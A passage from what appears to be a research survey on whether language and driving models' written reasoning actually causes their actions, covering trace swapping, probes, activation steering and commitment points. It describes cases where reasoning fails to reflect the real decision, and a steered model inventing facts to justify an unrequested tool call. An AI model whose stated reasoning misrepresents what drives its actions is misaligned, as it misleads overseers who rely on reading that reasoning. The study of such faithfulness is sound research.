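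| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 71.1 |

The reported faithfulness gains are 4 percentage points over the planner rewarded for agreeing with expert reasoning and 18 points over the one rewarded only for low trajectory error. Pinocchio's planner had about 4% higher trajectory error than the second of these. Gemini scored the final traces and also supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's particular standards.

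Nearly 39% of the best planner's traces still failed at least one check. If the checks were perfect and the proposition held, this would show that the planner isn't mechanistically faithful.

Only the swapped-reasoning planner had its reasoning text replaced during training. For each of its trajectories, the software substituted reasoning that argued for a different manoeuvre and measured how much less likely the trajectory became. This rewards dependence on the text fairly directly, yet the planner passed every check 43.9% of the time, about the same as the 43.4% for the planner rewarded only for low trajectory error. None of Foutter and colleagues' evaluations replaces the text, so we can't tell whether this reward or Pinocchio's made the trajectories depend more on the reasoning.

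### Adding a hazard to the scene

The last experiment used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to the images of 66 scenes, and then to judge whether each model's reasoning and path responded to it.

| Appropriate response (%) | Reasoning | Path | Both, and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio planner | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
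| Low trajectory error only | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5 comes from the last column and is based on about five scenes compared with three, too few to show a reliable difference.

The Pinocchio planner's path responded well in 21 scenes, but its reasoning properly identified the hazard in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that its reasoning had missed or described poorly. This suggests that the image affected the path directly, not only through the reasoning. However, the judge also failed reasoning that mentioned the hazard vaguely, and vague text could still have influenced the path.

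### Consistency and dependence in other driving models

Other researchers have replaced the reasoning in driving models. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning text of four models and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three models in a simulator and checked whether each car's behavior matched its text.

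| Model | Does the car do what the text says? | Does the text's meaning affect the path? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Usually: it went the stated way, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes | Little: deleting the text mattered more than changing its meaning |
| ORION | Usually: 74–100% agreement on speed | No clear sign: shuffling the words left the effect unchanged |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Often not: it went the stated way in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes: a rewritten decision moved the path by 0.64 m on average |

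AutoVLA and ORION show that the converse's failure is a practical problem. Their text agrees with their driving, but the meaning of the text has little influence on the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced an ORION trace that made the car slow down with repetitions of the word "depicts", the car slowed down almost twice as much as it had with the original trace.

Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite pattern, though its low agreement may be partly an artefact of how Manalu and colleagues judged direction, which was by the side the path ended on. Many of the model's statements may describe small moves within a lane, like its "nudge right" for a stopped truck. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right can still end up on the left. Foutter and colleagues warned about this in the instructions for their annotator model.

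The two studies describe the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's text differently. Manalu and colleagues call it weak, because the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the model can evidently find much the same path without it. Nguyen and colleagues call the text strongly causal. When they inserted reasoning about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle was 20 m behind its normal position after six seconds. But they treat their figures as upper bounds, and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may have made it rely more on text. Both studies find that the meaning of the text matters, but neither finds anything close to a strict chain, in which each step depends only on the one before.

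In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning while keeping it closer to what Alpamayo-1.5 would write itself than a handwritten edit does. A separate model predicted when a trace was likely to be wrong, and software then shifted the odds among the ten most likely next tokens. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 hardest clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, so the corrected reasoning improved the driving there as well as influencing it.

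Weaker evidence for the opposite view comes from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which compares driving models trained with different inputs. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores little, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. The paper proposes that reasoning is a by-product of training. But Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one of them uses the text it writes. The same limitation applies to a finding in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) that how well models answer causal questions about a scene doesn't correlate with how well they predict the right path.

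### Robot arms

*Do What You Say* (2025), which studies robots that handle objects, counts an action as aligned with the robot's reasoning if what the robot sees afterwards satisfies the subgoal in its written plan. As Foutter and colleagues describe the method, software discards candidate actions that don't fit the plan. A different plan would lead the software to keep a different candidate, so the executed action depends on the text even if the network ignores its plan when it proposes actions. This dependence is a property of the whole system and isn't evidence that the network itself uses the plan.

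Two studies replaced the reasoning in the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, with seemingly conflicting results. Karnik and colleagues found that correcting its reasoning left task success at about 78%. When the text described an intent to grasp or release, the gripper moved as described 9.0% of the time, the opposite way 14.9%, and barely at all in the rest. Some of those intents may have been for later. In 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none, differences small enough to be noise. The replacements changed many gripper commands, but not in the direction the text described.

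Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a large effect when they changed the instruction as well. They replaced object names in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can't work out which one to do from the image alone.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
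| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5 |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3 |

The results probably disagree because the reasoning was redundant in Karnik and colleagues' tests, where the instruction was always correct and the robot could do the task without its reasoning. When Trinh and colleagues corrupted the instruction, the reasoning was the only input that still contained the goal, and it raised success by 48 points.

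These results give a rough numerical test of full mediation. If the actions depended only on the reasoning, correct reasoning would have restored success to about 97% whatever the instruction said, but success reached only 59%. Part of the shortfall could come from how the text was inserted, which duplicated the markers around it. Trinh and colleagues didn't measure how that duplication affects success. But when the instruction was correct, reasoning about the wrong objects lowered success by only 21 points, which is hard to explain unless the instruction affects the action directly.

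## Replacing an agent's reasoning in file-system and household tasks

Replacing a robot's reasoning had little effect when the instruction already contained the goal. In the file-system task of Mouseli and Moayedi, by contrast, the agent often has to work out a lock value that the prompt doesn't state. The task has three log files and a report, which must be locked at the end. The agent issues one command per turn for up to eight turns, and checking a file's lock uses a turn. The unexplained toggles come after its second, fourth and sixth commands.

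The experiments tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Each can write a block of reasoning before its command or give the command directly, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. The main measure, the violation rate, is how often an attempt to move or delete a file still in the log folder targets a locked one.

### Whether the history contains earlier reasoning

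The survey of agentic reasoning includes every past trace in the history h. In a real agent, whether past traces stay in the history depends on the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the model's input. Alibaba's Qwen team advises developers to leave earlier reasoning out of Qwen3-8B's history, and the model's template does so. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template keeps any reasoning written since the last user message that wasn't a tool result and deletes the rest. Mouseli and Moayedi sent each observation as a user message, so by default their agents lost their reasoning after every command. If the observations had been sent as tool results, the template would have kept the reasoning. Qwen reversed the default for the later Qwen3.8-27B, whose template keeps all earlier reasoning unless a developer turns this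 off.

The same policy π(z, a | h) can therefore describe different agents. If the software deletes earlier reasoning, h shrinks to (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), and that reasoning can affect the current reasoning only through the commands it led to.

Mouseli and Moayedi separated the effect of generating new reasoning from the effect of keeping earlier reasoning. They kept the agent's past commands alone, its past replies (which often included a short note about the files), or its past replies and reasoning together. All observations and commands stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out the locks.

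| Reasons before the command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B: violations (%) | Qwen3-8B: task success (%) | Qwen3.5-9B: violations (%) | Qwen3.5-9B: task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8 | 44 | 15.2 | 35 |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 53 |
| Yes | Replies | 2.3 | 74 | 3.7 | 53 |
| Yes | Replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 76 | 3.4 | 65 |

Generating reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points when only the commands were kept. Keeping the reasoning too lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two reductions were 10.4 and 1.4 points. Reasoning also reduced violations in every other Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These comparisons don't hold computation constant, because an agent that reasons runs the network many more times.

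The limits of one forward pass don't explain why these agents need to reason. Most of Qwen3-8B's violations without reasoning weren't failures to track toggles. Of 112 violations involving log files, 106 were at files whose value was last stated as "locked" and had not changed since.

Retaining earlier reasoning in the prompt had little effect on Qwen3-8B's violation rate, but the agent may still have relied on that reasoning instead of repeating it. It wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn with the earlier reasoning in the prompt, compared with 8,300 without it.

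Retention mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning. With reasoning, it was 4.6% when only the commands were kept, 4.8% when only the replies were kept, and 1.7% when all the reasoning was kept.

Retained text also helped agents that did not reason before the current command. On 400 saved decisions, keeping all earlier text cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Keeping only the replies worked about as well. Part of the improvement came from caution, since Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files when all earlier text was kept, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh from the commands.

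In a plain-text format without the chat template, earlier reasoning in the history affected whether Qwen3-8B reasoned at all. When the history contained only commands, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns, apparently continuing the pattern. Its violation rate was 17.7%, compared with 7.6% when the history included its reasoning.

### Notes that go out of date

A note describes which files were locked when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent correctly writes "beta.log is unlocked", and a background job then locks the file. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 decisions with a correct note of this kind. They kept the earlier replies in the prompt and compared the next command with and without an announcement that the file's lock had just been toggled.

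| Agent | Moves the file, no new toggle (of 75) | Moves the file after the toggle locks it (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no current reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, current reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no current reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, current reasoning | 40 | 1 |

Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly responded to the announcement. The model moved the locked file only 10 times when the prompt contained no notes, so the outdated note did harm. With current reasoning, both models responded much more, and Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file first.

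Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves with current reasoning. In all 21, the model concluded in its trace that the file was unlocked, and the same file had been toggled earlier in the episode. The model seems to have confused the new announcement with the old one. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with the command it followed reduced the unsafe moves from 26 to 13, but the labels had no clear effect on the agent that didn't reason. The model therefore made these mistakes when it wrote the trace from the history, and its command then matched the mistaken conclusion.

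### Dots, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

If current reasoning helps only by giving the network more tokens to process, other text of the same length should help too. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and changed only the text between the history and the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
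| None | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| One dot per token of the model's own reasoning | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

Neither dots nor fluent reasoning about different locks lowered the violation rate, so the benefit depends on the reasoning's content about the current history.

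More surprisingly, Qwen3-8B committed more violations with the table than with no text at all (32 compared with 21), even though the table gave it every fact it needed. The model checked files 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79, often for files that the table listed as locked. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that the model uses reasoning both to work out the current locks and to connect them to the commands that the task allows. But they placed the table after an empty reasoning block, so its position and format may also have made it less effective than the model's own reasoning.

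Mouseli and Moayedi found similar evidence when they asked the models directly whether each file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. When the last stated values were still current, Qwen3-8B without reasoning gave a locked file a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one 99% of the time, so it could report the kind of lock that it most often violated. After an odd number of toggles, the figure fell to 28%, so the answers tended to follow the outdated value. The model's own reasoning raised the 28% to 77%.

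### Swapping reasoning between histories

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the model's command follows its reasoning when that reasoning conflicts with the history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in the initial lock value of one log file. Nothing later in either history mentioned that lock. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and they then tested all four combinations of history and reasoning.

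| File in the history | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B: moves the file (of 114) | Qwen3.5-9B: moves the file (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Locked | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

The agents never moved the locked file when they used their own reasoning. Given the other version's reasoning, they moved it about as often as if it had been unlocked, even though the prompt still listed the file as locked and included the rule against touching locked files.

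The choice of command is almost what full mediation would predict, but the log-probabilities show that the history also has a direct effect. With the "locked" reasoning in place, changing the history from locked to unlocked raised Qwen3-8B's average log-probability of the move from −29.3 to −21.8, whereas full mediation predicts no change. Changing only the reasoning raised it from −29.3 to −13.6. In this task, the direct effect is rarely strong enough to change the command.

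A smaller edit had much less effect. Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with an instruction not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agent's command seems to depend more on the plan at the end of the trace than on the facts listed before it. An experimenter who edited only the facts might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored its reasoning.

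In a harder version, a background job toggled the file's lock once after the opening message, so the file's current state was the opposite of the stated one. The pairs in this version differ in whether the file is currently locked.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B: moves the file when locked / unlocked (of 122) | Qwen3.5-9B: moves the file when locked / unlocked (of 303) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 4 | 98 / 13 |
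| The model's own | 4 / 37 | 7 / 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 / 4 | 12 / 7 |

Without reasoning, both models followed the outdated opening value. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly got the lock right, but with the swapped reasoning it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Its commands depended on the reasoning even when the model had to infer the lock.

Mouseli and Moayedi report that a swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, but this isn't evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. A swap can change the command only if the two traces recommend different commands, and here they rarely did, since the model's own reasoning led to 7 moves in one version and 12 in the other. With the swap, the counts were exactly reversed, at 12 and 7, as we would expect if the moves followed the supplied text.

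### A model trained to resist wrong reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Critical Training* that a model playing the household game ALFWorld can learn to act against the reasoning in its context. At each step of successful demonstrations, they paired the expert's action with a different one proposed by the untrained model. During training, Qwen3-8B reasoned about each pair and picked one action. It earned 1 point for the expert's action and 0.1 for another legal action, and lost 0.5 if it omitted the required tags around its answer. The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

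They then tested the model on 400 new pairs. In one condition, they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as if the model had written it, and let the model output only its final choice.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct with wrong reasoning inserted | 2.25 | 50.75 |
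| Follows the wrong reasoning | 81.75 | 28.25 |

(In the last condition, 16% of answers before training and 21% after it were neither correct nor the action that the argument favoured.)

The original model followed the inserted argument much as the file-system agents followed swapped reasoning. After training, the model chose correctly about half the time even though the argument favoured the wrong action, so the information behind those correct choices probably came from the history by the direct path.

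The fall from 81.75% to 28.25% somewhat overstates the change in how much the text matters. Without any reasoning, the original model was wrong 53.75% of the time, so it would often have picked the wrong action anyway. The inserted argument therefore raised its rate of picking that action by at least 28 percentage points, compared with at least 9 for the trained model. Accuracy fell by 44 points in the original model and by 30 in the trained one, so the trained model was more resistant but still substantially affected.

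Liu and colleagues also report that removing the trained model's own reasoning lowered its accuracy by 5.75 points, and conclude that the reasoning is relevant to its choices. The drop is a little over two standard errors if the two scores are independent, and it could partly reflect the computation lost when the reasoning is removed. The original model was about equally accurate with and without its own reasoning, although supplied wrong reasoning nearly always misled it, so a model can be easy to steer with supplied text without benefiting on average from the text it writes.

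Liu and colleagues cite Liu and Han (2026), *ICA Lens*, for the intervention, but that work intervenes on activations rather than text. Liu and Han look for directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable features, such as financial contexts. In one test, they set the features most associated with a news category to zero and measured how much this affected probes for that category and for others. Both methods change something inside a running model and measure the effect. The procedure for inserting an argument comes from Liu and colleagues' own description. A closer precedent is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which Mouseli and Moayedi cite for truncating reasoning, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler.

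### Resistance and reliance

Resistance to wrong reasoning makes an agent more accurate, but it also makes the agent's reasoning less useful for predicting its actions. Someone who read the inserted argument and expected the trained model to follow it would have been wrong more than 70% of the time. By contrast, the file-system agents' commands are easy to predict from their reasoning, but a mistaken or altered trace can lead them to break a rule that is still in the prompt.

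An agent could avoid both problems by correcting the mistake in its written reasoning. Its action would then agree with the completed trace, and a reader could see the reason for the change. Neither experiment allowed this, because the software ended the reasoning before the model chose an action. The trained model could resist the inserted argument only through the direct path. Letting it continue writing after the argument would show whether it writes a correction or acts against the argument without one.

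The two results aren't directly comparable. The swapped traces came from the same model and a nearly identical history. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they produced the arguments they inserted, and training may have changed the model's style enough to make that text less familiar. Their agent also chose between two listed actions, whereas the file-system agent could issue any command. And they tested the model right after the comparison training, before the further training that produces their finished agent, which may respond differently.

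### Supplied reasoning and the agent's own

Replacing the agent's reasoning trace shows whether the agent follows the trace or the history when the two conflict. They normally agree, so the result may reveal little about the agent's usual behaviour.

Some of the supplied traces were also unusual themselves. Mouseli and Moayedi generated their saved-history traces by always choosing the most probable next token. Qwen's model card warns against doing this while Qwen3-8B reasons, because it can cause endless repetition. In the first swap experiment, about a quarter of the Qwen3-8B traces hit the length limit before finishing.

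The 21 unsafe moves after a toggle are closer to natural evidence, because the model misread the history on its own and its command matched the mistaken conclusion. However, Mouseli and Moayedi selected these traces because the agent had moved the file, so the traces don't show how often it would have ignored such a conclusion. A better test would sample many traces for the same history, group them by what they conclude, and compare the commands that follow.

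These interventions tested only two models, both from one developer, with eight and nine billion parameters. The file system had four files, and every observation stayed in the prompt. If the software had to delete or summarise old observations during a longer task, retained reasoning might be the only record of some facts, and its effect could be much larger than 0.5 points.

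## Action choices readable before the reasoning is written

Swapping traces shows how an agent uses the reasoning in its context, but not whether it had chosen an action before writing any. Several studies from 2026 look for that choice inside the network. Most train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the action from the model's internal activations. If a probe succeeds at the end of the prompt, where the trace z is still empty, the action was predictable before the model wrote any reasoning.

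### Probing a tool call

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of whether to call a tool, using two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. In When2Call, each example has a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. Calling a tool is right in about 57% of the examples. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. The second benchmark, built from BFCL, includes both simple requests that a tool can meet and requests that fit none of the available tools.

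Each model worked through the examples, and the researchers recorded its activations at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. If y is the vector of activations at one layer and position, the probe computes

P(call) = σ(w · y)

The weights w set how much each number in y counts for or against a call, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w so that this probability matches what the model went on to do.

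The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with a call than to a random example without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Before any reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way into the reasoning it fell, but it rose close to 1 by the end. The early and final probes agreed on more than 80% of the examples.

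These figures are for the best layer in a sweep, so they may be slightly optimistic. A larger problem is that Esakkiraja and colleagues report no classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. In the BFCL benchmark, the examples that call for a tool come from different subsets than the examples that call for none, where the tools offered don't match the request. A probe that detects this mismatch will predict the action well, even though the mismatch is a fact about the history h that may be the reason for the choice, and not the choice itself.

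The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicts whether a task needs a tool, not whether the model will call one. Software then starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it needs a tool or that it can solve the task directly. The method is useful only if the model's own choices don't already fully reflect the information the probe can read.

### Steering the choice

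To test whether the activations affect the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed them. They averaged the activations before reasoning over examples where the model called a tool, did the same for examples where it didn't, and took the difference:

v = (average y with a call) − (average y without a call)

*Activation steering* adds a multiple of this vector while the model runs, so that y becomes y + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many of 100 held-out decisions changed at the strongest setting. GLM-Z1-9B had no non-reasoning mode.

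| Model and benchmark | Calls removed, with reasoning (%) | Calls removed, without reasoning (%) | Calls added, with reasoning (%) | Calls added, without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | – | 79 | – |

The abstract gives the range as 7–79%, although the lowest rate with reasoning at this setting is 11%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

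In one example where steering changed the decision, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model writes that it can't play music. Under steering, it writes that the tool only adjusts the volume but that this may be what the user wants, and then sets the volume to 100.

Two language-model judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the changes into six categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53, the response used invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. The pattern was less clear when steering removed a call. The judges agreed on 27 of those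 cases and attributed 18 to longer hedging. They also had access to the direction of steering, which may have influenced their labels.

These results show that an internal change can alter both the action and the reasons the model gives for it, but not that the model decided first and justified itself afterwards. The researchers computed v from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. So v could have changed the action directly or by changing the reasoning, since even invented reasons can cause a tool call.

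Steering changed Qwen3-4B's decisions more often with reasoning than without it. This is consistent with the reasoning text carrying part of the effect, but a long trace also gives the steering vector many more tokens to act on. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could paste the steered trace into an unsteered run. If the model still set the volume to 100, the text alone would be enough to produce the effect.

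### The car-wash question

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, July 2026) tested something different, although it is sometimes treated as a replication. It reproduced a mistake first seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the open model Qwen3-8B. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away, and the model must say whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car needs to be there.

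In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six. Reasoning helped very little, though nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with reasoning. (In an earlier version with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning had seemed to help more, but many of those traces had run out of space before reaching an answer.)

Jo then asked an *activation oracle*, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle chose "walk" for only 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. For readings taken just before the recommendation, it chose "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving.

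Jo interprets this as a default towards walking that extended reasoning occasionally overrides. But these readings come immediately before the recommendation, when any override should mostly have happened already. They also don't predict the action, since "walk" was at least as common in the runs that ended in "drive". The oracle may be detecting that the prompt describes a short trip, which is true of every run.

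The evidence for a choice before the reasoning is weaker still. At the start of the reply, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 walking runs, and the increase from there to the recommendation was not statistically significant. The result also depends on how the oracle's question is worded. When the activations included the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs with the two-option question but in only 2 with an open question about the coming answer. The study tested one model on one question, using activations from one layer.

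### A decision that appears late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found little sign of an early decision in the same Qwen3-8B model. Their agent follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the correct choice at about 13% of decision points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong fact.

They compared each probe with a classifier given only the input text. They tested each probe within one type of situation at a time, so that it couldn't succeed by distinguishing between kinds of conversation. They also chose the layer without using the test examples.

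| Model and position | AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Original model, input text only | 0.631 |
| Original model, before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Original model, 25–75% through the reasoning | 0.64–0.68 |
| Original model, end of reasoning | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned model without reasoning, input text only | 0.621 |
| Fine-tuned model without reasoning, end of prompt | 0.997 |

For the original model, the probe barely outperformed the text classifier until the last quarter of the reasoning. The 0.997 comes from a version that Mendi and Bent fine-tuned to output the decision directly, so the comparison changes the model's weights as well as whether it reasons first. With neither reasoning nor fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have been silent.

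The two high figures also both come from the last position before the action. A model that doesn't reason has to produce its decision straight after the prompt, so the decision should be readable there, while a model that reasons has to produce it after the trace. At the end of the trace, the probe may also be reading a conclusion that the model has just written down, and Mendi and Bent report no baseline that predicts the decision from the trace's text.

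The tasks probably explain part of the difference from the tool-calling results. The prompt often makes it clear whether a tool fits a request, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation is a less obvious judgement. Mendi and Bent did find that the type of situation was readable early, so the model seemed to represent what was missing from the conversation before it represented what to do about it. Before reasoning, a probe identified which of five types applied 50.6% of the time, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Its accuracy fell to 33.5% by the end of the reasoning.

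The stricter controls may explain the rest, since mixing types of situation made the early decision look more readable than it was. But the decision doesn't always become readable late. Most of these tests used three-line contexts, and in complete conversations there was a modest early signal beyond what the text classifier could find. Nobody has yet applied the same controls to the tool-calling benchmarks.

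Reasoning can also influence an action before the action becomes readable. Keeping only the first half of the trace changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The first half therefore preserved more of the original decisions than filler did, although a probe at the halfway point could not predict those decisions better than a prediction from the input text.

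### Measuring the belief-action gap

An agent may represent its situation correctly and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this in a grid world. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moves up, down, left or right on a 9 × 9 map to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The prompt shows the whole map, including the agent's position, but no earlier moves.

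The measure needs a belief and a set of values. The belief comes from probes that estimate where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The values come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for values that would make the agent's actual moves likely. If g(x, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from state x, the *belief-action gap* is

gap = max over a′ of E[g(x, a′)] − E[g(x, a)]

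where E[·] averages over the states x according to the belief. The gap is the value that the agent gives up by choosing a instead of the best single move under that belief.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probes assign a 70% probability to the agent being in cell A and 30% to cell B.

| Position | Probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
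| Cell B | 0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | – | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Going up averages 2.8 and going right averages 2.2, so the gap is 0.6 if the agent goes right. An agent that knew its cell could go up in A and right in B and average 4.3, which is 1.5 more than always going up. Okcu and colleagues keep this 1.5 separate from the gap because it measures the loss from uncertainty, not from a poor choice.

Over 3,194 decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the moves became more consistent with the estimated belief. But the estimate also became less precise. The probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, which raised the value of knowing the state from 0.214 to 0.314. The agent may not have become less certain, since its position was still in the prompt.

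Part of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit to the model's moves, not a better use of information. For the "before" figure, the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and fitted a separate set of values to those moves. Those values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves, when guessing among four moves would get 25%. The values fitted to moves made after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Values that predict an agent's moves better will usually make those moves look more consistent.

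Three moves into a wall are more direct evidence that an agent can fail to use available information. In separate queries, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked, although it had chosen that direction. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and a separate query may bring out information that the model hadn't used when it moved.

### Commitment points

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's choice of move during the reasoning. They stopped each trace at up to 80 places, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move. The *commitment point* is the earliest of these places after which the most probable move never changes.

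Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 0.49 of the way through the trace. The preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before it settled. With no reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34. This probability rose to 0.92 over the final quarter of the trace.

The early figure is much less decisive than the tool-calling results would suggest. A good move depends on a route through the grid, which may take several dependent steps to work out. The move eventually chosen started with a probability of 0.66 when it was to the right, but 0.14 when it was up or down.

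In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a sentence stating the final move, the model's preference had almost always stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. But only 37% of all decisions settled before the trace first mentioned any candidate move, so the model had often begun to compare moves in writing before it committed to one.

Nobody can identify a commitment point while the model is still reasoning, because the definition depends on everything that follows. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move had an 8.9% chance of changing again. The text after the commitment point may still be useful, since it could catch a mistake in another run. Words associated with checking were 3.73 times as frequent in this text as in the text before the commitment point.

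### Transplanted reasoning and edited activations

To test whether the reasoning text affects the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model mostly followed the supplied reasoning, as with the swapped traces in the file-system task. Over 396 such pairs, the move originally chosen after that reasoning had an average probability of 0.60–0.67, depending on where the researchers cut the trace, compared with 0.13–0.17 for the move originally chosen for the prompt.

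Transplanting only the first 10% of a trace had almost as strong an effect. This is surprising, because in ordinary runs the model gave its eventual move a probability of only about 0.35 over the first tenth of its reasoning. The transplanted pairs may not have been typical of all decisions.

They also added one sentence that named the second most likely move as correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time. However, the model had to answer immediately and may have copied the last move it read. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences and let models continue reasoning, the effects clustered near zero.

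Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer because a probe there could predict how decisive the model was.

| Edit to the last 12 reasoning tokens | Model chose the intended move (%) |
|---|---|
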